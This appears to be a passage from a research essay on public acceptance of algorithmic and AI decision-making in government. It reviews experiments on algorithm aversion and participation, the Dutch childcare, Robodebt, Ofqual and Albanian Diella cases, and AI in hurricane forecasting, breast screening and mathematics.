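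People can agree to a procedure in name only, just as a human can oversee one in name only. In the refund version of Chen and colleagues' 2022 experiment, a customer had to go to arbitration because the shop's terms of purchase required it. Respondents gave the human arbitrator an average of 3.6 for fairness, compared with 4.6 for the human bail judge and 5.0 for the human sentencing judge. They may have resented a procedure that the shop had in effect chosen, although the cases differ in other ways too. A phone company that put an AI arbitrator in its small print could say that every customer had agreed to it, even though most would learn about it only when they had a complaint.

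## Experiments with real consequences for participants

Researchers can give participants something to lose by paying them, hiring them or letting someone else divide their earnings. The sums are usually only a few dollars, but participants who distrust a machine have to act on that distrust, which may cost them money.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to an algorithm that is at least as good, and algorithm appreciation is the reverse. The two best-known papers on the subject seem to contradict each other.

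In the first of five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They used eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well real students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants first practised on 15 students and saw their own errors, while others saw the model's errors, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction that came close enough.

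Participants would have earned $1.78 on average using the model's predictions and $1.38 using their own. Yet those who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 among participants who had seen no predictions and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

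Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move towards advice:

*weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice that the answer was 163 pounds, and guessed again, with a chance of a $10 prize for accuracy. Someone who moved from 143 to 153, halfway to the advice, gave it a weight of 50%. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 45% when it was labelled as an algorithm's and 30% when the same advice was labelled as other people's. Logg and colleagues also asked researchers in the field to predict the result of a similar experiment, and the researchers expected the opposite of what happened.

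The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants also tended to choose the model if they had not seen it make predictions. The human alternative also differed, since most of Dietvorst's participants were choosing between the model's predictions and their own, and people tend to overrate their own judgement. But overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because in Dietvorst's last experiment the alternative was a stranger's predictions, and seeing the model err still made people less likely to choose it.

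An AI that decides a million benefit claims will make some mistakes that the public sees, so a government can't rely on the goodwill people show towards an algorithm they haven't seen fail. Officials may be harder to persuade than the public. In Logg's final experiment, national security professionals gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

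*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up to Dietvorst's experiments, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts slightly. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found a small average benefit. Letting caseworkers adjust an AI's scores might therefore make them more willing to use it, but it would do less for claimants, who can't adjust the scores.

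### What newer research adds

Meta-analyses suggest that people have no fixed attitude to algorithms. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes one that pooled 163 studies. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for the decision to be tailored to the individual. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans by about half a standard deviation. People might therefore welcome an AI that picks tax returns to audit but resist one that judges disability claims, because claimants are likely to think their own condition is unlike anyone else's.

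*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. On average, people were slightly averse to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. The change was clearest in judgements of how competent AI is. This fits the progress of the technology and makes older experiments with simple formulas a poor guide to current reactions. However, most of this research concerns consumers, and people can accept that a machine is competent without accepting that it has a right to rule on their case.

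Studies disagree on whether people resist AI more when something is at stake. *Not all AI is created equal* found smaller effects in more realistic studies, so imaginary scenarios may exaggerate resistance. But in the meta-analysis that MIT describes, the preference for AI was weaker in what people did than in what they said. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a third meta-analysis, on generative AI, which separated people who must decide whether to follow advice from bystanders who rate it, and found that those with a decision to make strongly preferred human advice. Only 67 of the 440 results in *Not all AI is created equal* measured behaviour, so the few experiments in which decisions affected the participants deserve a closer look.

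### Letting an algorithm divide the money

*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) tested binding decisions about how to redistribute participants' earnings, rather than advice they could ignore. The participants, nearly all of them students, earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle. Each then saw a partner's tokens beside their own and chose whether an uninvolved person, paid a flat fee, or an algorithm based on a survey of 506 people would decide on a fair division. For example, if one partner had earned 100 tokens from counting and the other none, 76% of the people surveyed would not have redistributed those tokens, so the algorithm left them alone with a probability of 76%. If the partners disagreed about who should decide, the decision-maker was chosen at random.

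The 192 participants made this choice six times each, with different partners, and chose the algorithm about 64% of the time. But when they later saw the results, they rated the human's decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's on seven-point scales of satisfaction and fairness, after adjusting for how many tokens they gained or lost.

Participants may have chosen the algorithm partly because it represented hundreds of people, while the human represented only one. Chugunova and Luhan doubt that participants were avoiding the risk of an eccentric individual, because cautious people were no more likely than others to choose the algorithm. A more direct test would let participants choose between the algorithm and a human who applied the same survey results.

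Fear of bias does not seem to explain why participants chose the algorithm. Some learned which of two paintings their partner and the human decision-maker preferred, and a shared preference of this kind can be enough to make people favour their own group. They chose the algorithm 63% of the time when the human shared only their taste, and 65% of the time when the human shared only their partner's. This counts against the suggestion from the experiments on party and race that people turn to machines to escape a biased human, though a taste in paintings is a much weaker reason to suspect bias than a record of police searches.

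The algorithm handled each type of token separately, so 13% of its decisions followed no consistent principle, such as equal shares or rewarding effort, compared with 3% of the human decisions. Participants rated inconsistent decisions about 1.4 points less fair, whoever made them. Chugunova and Luhan expect a more consistent algorithm to close the gap in satisfaction. It would help, but some of the gap would probably persist, because the quarter-point estimate already accounts for inconsistency.

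The gap matters for any government that plans to justify using an AI by asking people in advance. Participants who got the type of decision-maker they had chosen were no more satisfied than those who didn't, and extra groups that had no choice were about as satisfied as the groups that did. A vote for an AI judge might therefore give it a mandate without making people more satisfied with its decisions. But nobody asked participants whether they felt bound by the decision, and a prior vote might matter more for that. The quarter-point gap is also small compared with the effect of losing tokens, which lowered fairness ratings by 0.9 points.

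### A say as an end or as a means

If people want a say only because it gets them the results they prefer, an AI that reliably produced those results could make their votes unnecessary. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026), a Max Planck discussion paper, addresses whether that is their only reason, using an earlier experiment on taxes that involved no AI.

Engel, Mittone and Morreale (2023), in *Outcomes or participation?*, recruited 98 people in Trento, Italy, most of them students. Each could earn 100 units, worth about €6, by moving sliders on a screen, and was then asked to pay 30 of them in tax. Participants knew nobody would check and there was no penalty for paying less. The money went to one or more of ten public bodies, including the Red Cross, the local hospital, the army and the tax authority. Participants said how much they would pay under each of four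 systems for choosing the recipients.

| How the recipients were chosen | Average tax paid (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.3 |
| The most popular body takes everything | 8.2 |
| The top three share the money | 10.9 |
| Every body gets a share in proportion to its support | 11.5 |

Participants paid two to three times as much tax when they had some influence over where it went. They also said how much of their earnings they would give up to replace the random draw with each of the other systems.

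To separate the two motives, Engel and colleagues asked participants which bodies they found acceptable and which three they expected to be most popular. Suppose Anna approves of the hospital and the Red Cross and expects both to win. If there is a vote, her money will probably go where she wants. Bruno approves only of the army and expects it to lose, so a vote is of little practical use to him. If people value a say for its own sake, Bruno should be about as willing as Anna to pay for a vote.

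People seem to have valued a vote mostly for the result they expected from it. The paper estimates that someone who accepted all three expected winners would give up about 5 units for a vote, while someone who accepted none would give up about 1, an amount too small to distinguish from zero.

The tax payments are harder to interpret. Engel and colleagues conclude that having a say also has some value of its own, because influence raised payments by exactly the same amount after they adjusted for how well each participant's wishes matched the expected winners. But that match was fixed for each participant, and every participant stated a payment for all four systems, so the adjustment could not have changed the differences between systems. Better evidence comes from another of their comparisons, in which influence raised payments by similar amounts whether people accepted many of the ten bodies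 or few, although with 98 participants the estimate is rough.

Engel's 2026 summary is more sweeping than the original. It says people seek input legitimacy as a means to output legitimacy, and leaves out the separate effect of having a say. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that people want a say mainly for the results and perhaps a little for its own sake. It also compared voting with a lottery, which is a poor stand-in for an AI. A fifth system, in which an AI predicted which bodies participants would approve of and paid those, would test the question directly. If people paid as much tax under that system as under a vote, it would be hard to argue that they cared about voting itself.

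*Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states* reports a field experiment in which residents took part in budget decisions. Their belief in the government's legitimacy rose and stayed higher, but on average they paid no more tax. Tax compliance rose among supporters of the governing party and fell among other people. According to the research centre IGC, which describes the work in Sierra Leone, both supporters and opponents of the mayor's party came to view the government more favourably, and some of the gains were largest after the promised services had arrived. This fits Engel's view that people judge having a say partly by what it delivers.

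### Working for an algorithm

The political scientists Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested whether people change their views on algorithms in government after an algorithm makes decisions about them. In February 2023 they began hiring American workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, and 1,502 workers completed all three rounds of surveys.

The first survey asked workers whether they would support an algorithm instead of a person making several public decisions, such as where to send police patrols and who should get food stamps or parole. They then learned about two further jobs, one paying $1 and the other $3. A few days later, a message told each worker which job they had got and whether an algorithm or a named member of staff had decided. In fact the assignment was random and the work was the same, so any difference in how people worked came from what they had been told.

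The work contained a second experiment, in which workers read eight comments by experts and rated their tone. Seven of the eight comments were favourable to AI for some workers and unfavourable for others. The remaining workers read about fashion. Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer invited the workers to a survey that repeated the policy questions.

Having an algorithm for a boss made no detectable difference to workers' views on policy, even if it had given them the worse job. The experiment was large enough that its margin of error rules out an effect much more than half the size of the one the favourable comments produced. Workers had also noticed who was in charge, and those assigned their jobs by the algorithm were less satisfied and put less effort into the task. Some who got the $1 job complained that an algorithm couldn't know them, while others said much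 the same of "Danielle" from the human team.

The comments changed people's views, and the change was still there days later. Favourable comments made workers 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and unfavourable comments made them 8 points less likely. Even workers who were sceptical at first became more favourable after reading the favourable comments. Views on parole and restraining orders hardly changed, so information seems to have least influence where a decision could take away someone's freedom.

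Among workers who read favourable comments, 26% named a comment about AI's accuracy as the most persuasive, and only 7% named one that said AI is more consistent than humans, who get tired and emotional. The historical cases suggested that neutrality would be more persuasive than accuracy. Perhaps that is true only when people distrust a particular official, and these workers were thinking about officials in general.

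### Will people simply get used to it?

Margalit and Raviv's results suggest that dealing with AI at work or as a customer does not make people more willing to be governed by it. Opinion polls in which use of AI rises while trust stays low also support this. Supporters of AI in government often expect resistance to fade as people gain experience of it, and these findings are evidence against that expectation for this kind of experience.

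Participants in Dietvorst's experiments reacted strongly to what they had seen an algorithm do, but they were judging the same model at the same task. Margalit and Raviv's workers did not generalise from a hiring decision to the use of AI for food stamps and police patrols. People may therefore learn a lot about a system they have seen work but apply very little of it to AI as a whole.

If so, people could still get used to a particular AI institution, as the theory of habit predicts. Margalit and Raviv did not test that. Their workers spent about eight minutes on the task and received one decision, worth $2. Nobody lived under the algorithm for years or saw friends and neighbours treat it as normal. The experiment also took place less than three months after ChatGPT came out, when only 15% of the workers were familiar with it. More than a billion people now use AI, and someone who talks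 to a chatbot every day has far more experience to generalise from than these workers did.

The effect of the comments may not hold in 2026. Margalit and Raviv found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans, but they warn that people may become less open to new information once the parties take sides. Their workers also read seven comments on one side and one on the other, whereas in a public campaign both sides would respond to each other.

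A government could test habituation properly by introducing an AI benefits office district by district, in random order, and surveying claimants every year. By the time the last districts got the system, claimants in the first would have had several years to get used to it. If those claimants accepted its decisions more readily than claimants in the last districts, even though error rates and waiting times were the same everywhere, habit would be the most likely reason.

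## What happened when governments put automated systems in charge

Governments usually introduce an automated system everywhere at once, rather than district by district with surveys along the way, and most people hear of it only when it goes wrong. Official inquiries later documented in detail what happened in the Netherlands, Australia and England. The systems in these countries relied on a risk score, an average and a ranking, respectively, and none resembled the AI of 2026. They did harm because officials treated the output as a decision.

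### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance, which the tax office pays in advance and checks later. From 2013 the office used a self-learning model to score claims for the risk of error. Officials reviewed the riskiest claims and could see their scores, but not the reasons for them. One indicator was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality, and the country's data protection authority later found that using it was unlawful and discriminatory.

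The model helped to pick the families, but the penalty came from how the tax office and the courts interpreted the law. Suppose a mother received €15,000 for a year and should have paid €1,500 of the fees herself, but could document paying only €1,300. The office could reject her whole claim over the missing €200 and demand the €15,000 back. If it decided she had been grossly negligent, it also refused her an affordable payment plan.

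Many of the victims never had a bad score. In 2014 human investigators suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud, and the tax office stopped payments to about 300 of the agency's clients. Parents could object, but they often waited a long time for an answer. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that the tax office had almost completely blacked out.

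The national ombudsman criticised the Eindhoven case in 2017. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL then pursued the story, along with two persistent members of parliament. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed the tax office, ministers, the courts and parliament itself. The government resigned on 15 January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

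The effect on trust is hard to isolate. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party gained a seat in the election two months later, and the same four parties formed the next government. Statistics Netherlands found that the share of people who trusted parliament had fallen to about a quarter by 2022, but the country had also been through a pandemic and a record-long coalition negotiation. The tax office kept collecting taxes. Easton's theory would predict that an old institution could survive a failure like this, but a country needs a tax office whether or not people trust it.

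### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every two weeks, and how much people get depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office records their income for the whole year. From 2016 the welfare department automatically compared the fortnightly and annual figures in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. If a recipient didn't explain a mismatch, the system divided the annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

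A simplified example shows how this could create a debt when nothing was owed. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, and a recipient can earn $100 before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $500 in each.

- Her income for the year is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000.
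- Averaging turns this into $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work.
- On an income of $1,000, her benefit would have been $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50.
- The system concludes that she received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in all.

She owed nothing, but the department could add a 10% recovery fee to her bill, raising it to $6,435, all but $65 of the benefits she had received. The method gives the right answer only for people with a steady income, and people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year seldom have one.

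Before Robodebt, staff who noticed a mismatch usually asked the employer for pay records. Under the scheme, the recipient had to find them, sometimes for jobs that had ended years earlier. The department had previously advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Without the manual checks, the department could go from handling about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Some people appealed to a tribunal and won. From March 2017, several tribunal members ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department accepted those decisions for the people concerned and did not appeal. An appeal would have led to a public ruling on the whole scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not know about them. Volunteers collected hundreds of stories on a website called #NotMyDebt.

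Robodebt ended in November 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt based on income averaging was unlawful. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law.

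The commission blamed people more than software. When critics told their stories to the press in 2017, the minister responsible, Alan Tudge, allowed information about recipients to reach journalists, which the commission called an abuse of power. Voters, most of whom had never received a debt notice, gave little sign of caring at first and re-elected the government in May 2019 while the scheme was still running.

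### England's exam grades

When the pandemic closed English schools in March 2020, the government cancelled the A-level exams that decide most university places. Teachers sent the exam regulator, Ofqual, a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual expected the predictions to be generous and used a statistical model to keep results in line with earlier years.

The model started from the grades that each school's pupils had achieved in a subject over the previous three years. It adjusted these grades if the current class had done better or worse than its predecessors in their exams at 16, and then gave them out in rank order. In a class of 20 at a school where 10% of pupils usually got an A and 30% a B, the top two pupils would get an A and the next six a B. The pupil ranked third would get a B even if her teachers were sure she deserved an A. The school might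 have received a third A if the class had done better at 16 than earlier classes, but her own past results affected her grade only through the class average.

Ofqual let teachers' grades stand in very small classes and gave them some weight in classes of up to about 15, because a pattern based on, say, five pupils is unreliable. Private schools have more small classes, and the share of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points on the year before, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives.

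Pupils got their results on 13 August, and about 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers had predicted. Pupils protested outside the education ministry with placards attacking the algorithm. They could not appeal on the ground that they deserved better. The government had promised two days before the results that a good mock exam mark could support an appeal. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them the same evening. On 17 August the government abandoned the model and gave every pupil the teacher's grade if it was higher.

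Ofqual had tested the model on results from 2019, and in a typical subject it gave roughly 60% of pupils the right grade. But ordinary marking is less reliable than most people assume. Ofqual had estimated in 2018 that the share of examiners' grades matching a senior examiner's ranged from about 96% in mathematics to 52% in English language and literature. Teachers' predictions weren't obviously more accurate than the model. They raised the share of top grades from about 25% in 2019 to 38%, whereas the model had produced 28%.

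The algorithm's replacement gave nobody a worse result, and almost everyone who had been angry had reason to accept it, so it is unclear whether people rejected the algorithm or the lower grades. A stricter test would have replaced the algorithm with human examiners who lowered just as many grades. Still, many of the complaints were about pupils being judged by the record of others at the same school, and a human panel that read each pupil's work would not have judged them that way. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for government statistics, reviewed the episode in 2021 and concluded that any statistical model would have struggled to win public confidence in those circumstances.

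Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned and the ministry's top civil servant lost his job, while the education secretary stayed for another year. In the experiments on blame, people held a judge responsible even when the judge had followed an algorithm's advice. Johnson's remark suggests that politicians hope to be treated more leniently than the judge was.

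### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government presented a chatbot as a cure for corruption among officials, which is much closer to the argument for AI government. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced the chatbot, Diella, as a member of his cabinet, with the face and voice of a woman in traditional dress. The Express Tribune (2025) reported the announcement that Diella would manage and award every public tender in which the government hires private companies, and Rama promised that tenders would be "100% free of corruption".

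The promise suited a country where, in Rama's words, everyone is a cousin. A video shown to parliament described Diella as having no relatives to favour and no friends to give contracts to, according to Digi24, a Romanian broadcaster relaying a report from the Spanish newspaper *El País*. The cities that hired a podestà from elsewhere had also wanted an official with no local ties.

However, Diella had no independence from the government. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) pointed out that the presidential decree made Rama personally responsible for setting up and running Diella. The government published nothing about its training data, its code or who supervised it. An IT specialist told DW that it was "just a chatbot". Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud, and suggested the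 programmer.

Rama later described a much smaller role for Diella, in which it would assist the government rather than award tenders itself. Digi24 quotes him as saying that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not the responsibility to govern or take final decisions.

In December 2025 a court placed Mirlinda Karçanaj, the head of the agency that built Diella, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders as part of a criminal group. They accuse other defendants of using violence and intimidation to make rival bidders withdraw, and Digi24 mentions the alleged kidnapping of a technology entrepreneur. By November 2026 Karçanaj only had to report regularly to prosecutors, who had seized assets worth €40 million from her and four other people, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears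 at SPAK over tender case*. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* (2026), which summarises an investigation by a network of journalists, notes that the contract for Diella was not among the suspect tenders and that no court had convicted anyone. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) found no sign that anyone had used Diella for wrongdoing.

The case damaged Diella's reputation anyway. Mark Marku, a university dean, said that allegations against the agency inevitably affect how credible its system seems (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). Protesters threw petrol bombs at Rama's office in January 2026, but they were demanding his resignation over corruption more generally, including charges against his deputy. Without surveys from before and after the arrests, nobody can say how much people trusted Diella to begin with or how much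 of that trust it lost.

Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice Diella uses, also took the government to court. She had signed a one-year contract in December 2024 for an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, and says nobody told her that it would become a minister. She asked for €1 million and an immediate stop to the use of her image. In February 2026 a court refused to suspend Diella while the case went on. NOA's *Kërkoi 1 milion USD nga 'Diella' për përdorim imazhi* (2026) reported that the judge also rejected her claim for damages, but Radio Nacional's *Ankesa për Diellan, Gjykata rrëzon kërkesën e aktores Anila Bisha* mentioned only the refusal to suspend. Bisha said that people who dislike the prime minister now hate her as well, which suggests that they don't see Diella as neutral.

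A year after the announcement, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, cites the head of the public procurement agency, who described the project as still in development. Diella is in use on e-Albania, where people can ask it aloud for a document and it finds the service and fills in the form. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes a November video message in which the government had Diella report more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents since January 2025. This service has attracted far less argument than the title of minister.

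In October 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected an attempt by 39 opposition members of parliament to annul the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. The court held that these passages created no new powers, so there was nothing for it to review. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), it described Diella as a platform with no legal personality that had never joined the cabinet, and said that responsibility for anything done through AI stays with the official who has the legal power to do it. Two judges dissented, arguing that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image, because a minister must be a person who can answer for decisions.

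Albania's case is the reverse of replacement by drift, because the government said a machine would decide while officials went on deciding. A leader can gain a reputation for neutrality this way without giving up any control, at least until people look into it. Rama seems to have recognised the problem. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reported that in November 2026 he announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, and said that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning". If they can, this may do more for confidence in Albanian tenders than the claim that Diella has no relatives to favour.

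### Automation that few people protest about

Danish and Swedish tax offices have sent people pre-filled tax returns for decades. Employers and banks report what they paid each person, software works out the tax, and most people only have to check the result. Since 2019, Estonia has automatically offered family benefits once parents register a birth, so they don't have to apply. These systems handle far more decisions than most of the notorious ones and have drawn very little protest.

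Australia's tax office pre-fills returns too, with the same annual income figures that the welfare department used for Robodebt. The woman in the example would have found $26,000 on her return, which would have been correct because income tax depends on the year's total. The Dutch tax office also pre-filled income tax returns throughout the childcare scandal. In each country, the public reacted very differently to the two systems, even though the Australian systems used the same data and the Dutch systems were run by the same agency.

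| System | What people had to prove | What they could do about a mistake | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare checks | That they had paid every euro of their share | Object, then go to courts that sided with the tax office | Ended after about six years; the government resigned |
| Robodebt | What they had earned in each fortnight, years later | Win at a tribunal, but only for themselves | Ended after more than three years |
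| English exam grades | Nothing they could prove would have counted | Very little | Withdrawn after four days |
| Diella | Nothing, since it has no known power to decide | Complain about the government | Still an assistant on a website |
| Pre-filled tax returns | That a figure is wrong, if it is | Correct it before paying | In use for decades |

Pre-filled tax returns put the burden of proof on the citizen, as the systems behind the scandals did, and in some countries silence counts as agreement. But the burden is easier to meet with a pre-filled return. Most people know roughly what they earned last year and can correct a wrong figure in a few minutes, before they lose any money. People who received Robodebt notices had to trace old employers while the department was already demanding payment. A pre-filled return also doesn't accuse anyone of anything.

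A right of appeal was not enough. Respondents in the experiments on visas and hiring valued one highly, but Dutch parents and Australian benefit recipients already had one. It failed them because the court agreed with the agency, or because a successful appeal changed nothing for the next person with the same problem. An automated system repeats its mistakes, so a ruling against one decision should require the agency to look for all the others like it. Neither the experiments nor most appeal laws cover this in much detail.

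How quickly a system ends seems to depend more on whether its victims are visible than on whether it does harm. England's pupils all opened their results on the same morning, with television cameras in their schools and parents who could ring their member of parliament. Dutch parents received separate letters over several years, and many thought they were the only ones. Their neighbours might also assume that anyone accused of benefit fraud was guilty. The pupils had other advantages, since university places were about to fill up and Scotland had already dropped a similar model on 11 August. But a system that harms scattered people with little social standing can probably run for a long time before the public objects.

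The reputation of whoever controls the system explains Albania better than the other cases. Diella's critics had no decisions to complain about, so they attacked Rama and the agency, much as people in Michigan had objected to who appointed their emergency managers. The Dutch tax office, by contrast, had a good reputation. This may have helped it carry on for so long, because judges and members of parliament assumed it was treating people properly.

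These comparisons rest on a biased sample. Scandals lead to inquiries, court judgments and books, while a system that works gets an entry in an annual report. If a government runs 1,000 automated systems and 5 become scandals, researchers who study only those 5 will learn how systems fail but not how often. They may also mistake common features for causes of failure, since many uncontroversial systems also make people prove things or give them poor ways to appeal.

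Silence doesn't prove acceptance either. The Dutch risk model attracted almost no public attention for years because the people it scored didn't know it existed. Governments have begun to publish registers of the algorithms they use, and the Dutch register has been online since 2022. Researchers could draw 100 systems at random from such a register and check a sample of each system's decisions for errors. They could also ask the people affected whether they knew software was involved and whether they thought it had the right to decide.

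## Professions in which AI already matches or beats the experts

Participants in the experiments usually had to take an AI's accuracy on trust. In hurricane forecasting, breast screening and mathematics, experts have measured or checked what AI can do, so we can see which objections remain once people accept that it works.

Professionals find answers, certify that they are good enough to use, take responsibility if an answer is wrong, and train the people who will do the work in thirty years. AI can take over some of these functions while people keep the others.

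### Hurricane forecasts

Lowry reported that Google DeepMind's model made five-day hurricane track forecasts with errors up to 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Yet the Center still issues the forecast, and this has caused little dispute.

One reason is that anyone can measure within days how far each forecast was from the storm's actual track. The Center itself reported that the model beat its own official forecasts for two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific in 2025, according to The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes*. A benefits agency has no such test, so if two caseworkers disagree about whether a woman with a back injury can work, they may never find out which of them was right.

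Forecasters also had little to lose, because they had relied on computer models for decades and the new model mostly displaced older ones. Forecasters at the Center worked with Google DeepMind (2026) on the research behind it. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reported that in 2026 the Center added the model to some of its consensus aids, which combine the forecasts of several models. Human specialists still decide how much weight to give each model.

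DeepMind's model finds patterns in past weather, while traditional models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher, said that not knowing why the model is right "makes us a little uncomfortable", according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). Forecasters use it anyway because they can judge it by its record. Danaher's objection to opaque decisions is stronger where results are harder to check.

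The Center's main argument for human forecasters is consistency. A county official deciding whether to evacuate a town can't plan if the 6 a.m. forecast has the storm hitting the town, the noon forecast has it missing, and the 6 p.m. forecast has it hitting again. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) explains that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to avoid such swings. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around, while the Center moved its forecast gradually east. Consistency alone doesn't require a person, though, because a program could also smooth the model's forecasts by averaging the last few.

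Dan Brown, the Center's head of operations, adds that an algorithm doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. A later model might do that. His colleague Wallace Hogsett makes the argument most likely to last. He said in WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) that the public needs experts to give it a coherent message about the risk.

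Specialists could still drift into approving whatever the model predicts. But outsiders can compare the Center's errors with the model's every season and see whether the specialists are improving on the model's forecasts or making them worse. Few agencies give the public a comparable way to detect this drift.

### Breast screening

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each woman's images for cancer risk. One radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists still decided whom to call back for more tests.

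Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for double reading, and raised no more false alarms. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those that screening missed, were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% (ecancer, 2026).

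The trial shows that radiologists with AI can do better than two radiologists without it, but it didn't test whether AI could do the job alone. For most women in the AI group, one radiologist did the reading instead of two, and radiologists still made the decision.

Americans seem to want much the same arrangement. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March poll that asked 1,397 adults what they would prefer if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. 81% chose a combination of the two, 14% only a human, and 3% only AI.

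Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of distrust in AI, yet 84% wanted AI to play some part. The question said that AI was more accurate than a human, but didn't say that it was more accurate than a human and AI together. People may have assumed that two readers catch more than one does, which is why Sweden originally used two radiologists. A better question would add that radiologists usually reduce accuracy when they overrule the AI. Anyone who still chose the combination would want the human for something other than accuracy, perhaps to explain the result or take responsibility for a mistake.

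People also want to know when AI is involved. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 81% of Americans thought a healthcare provider should tell them if it uses AI to analyse their scans, compared with 56% for scheduling an appointment. A hospital that gradually replaced its radiologists with AI without telling patients would be ignoring this wish, even if it found more cancers.

Americans have become less open to medical AI in general, despite evidence like the Swedish trial's. In a poll for Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. They may be more favourable to particular tools. Medical Economics (2026) describes a survey in which people reacted better to an AI tool for cervical cancer than to AI diagnosis in general.

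### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its library of theorems, certified the proof the next day, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported. They ran several independent programs to check the steps. They also confirmed that the theorem was identical to the hypothesis as Mathlib already defined it, and not an easier statement under the same name, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

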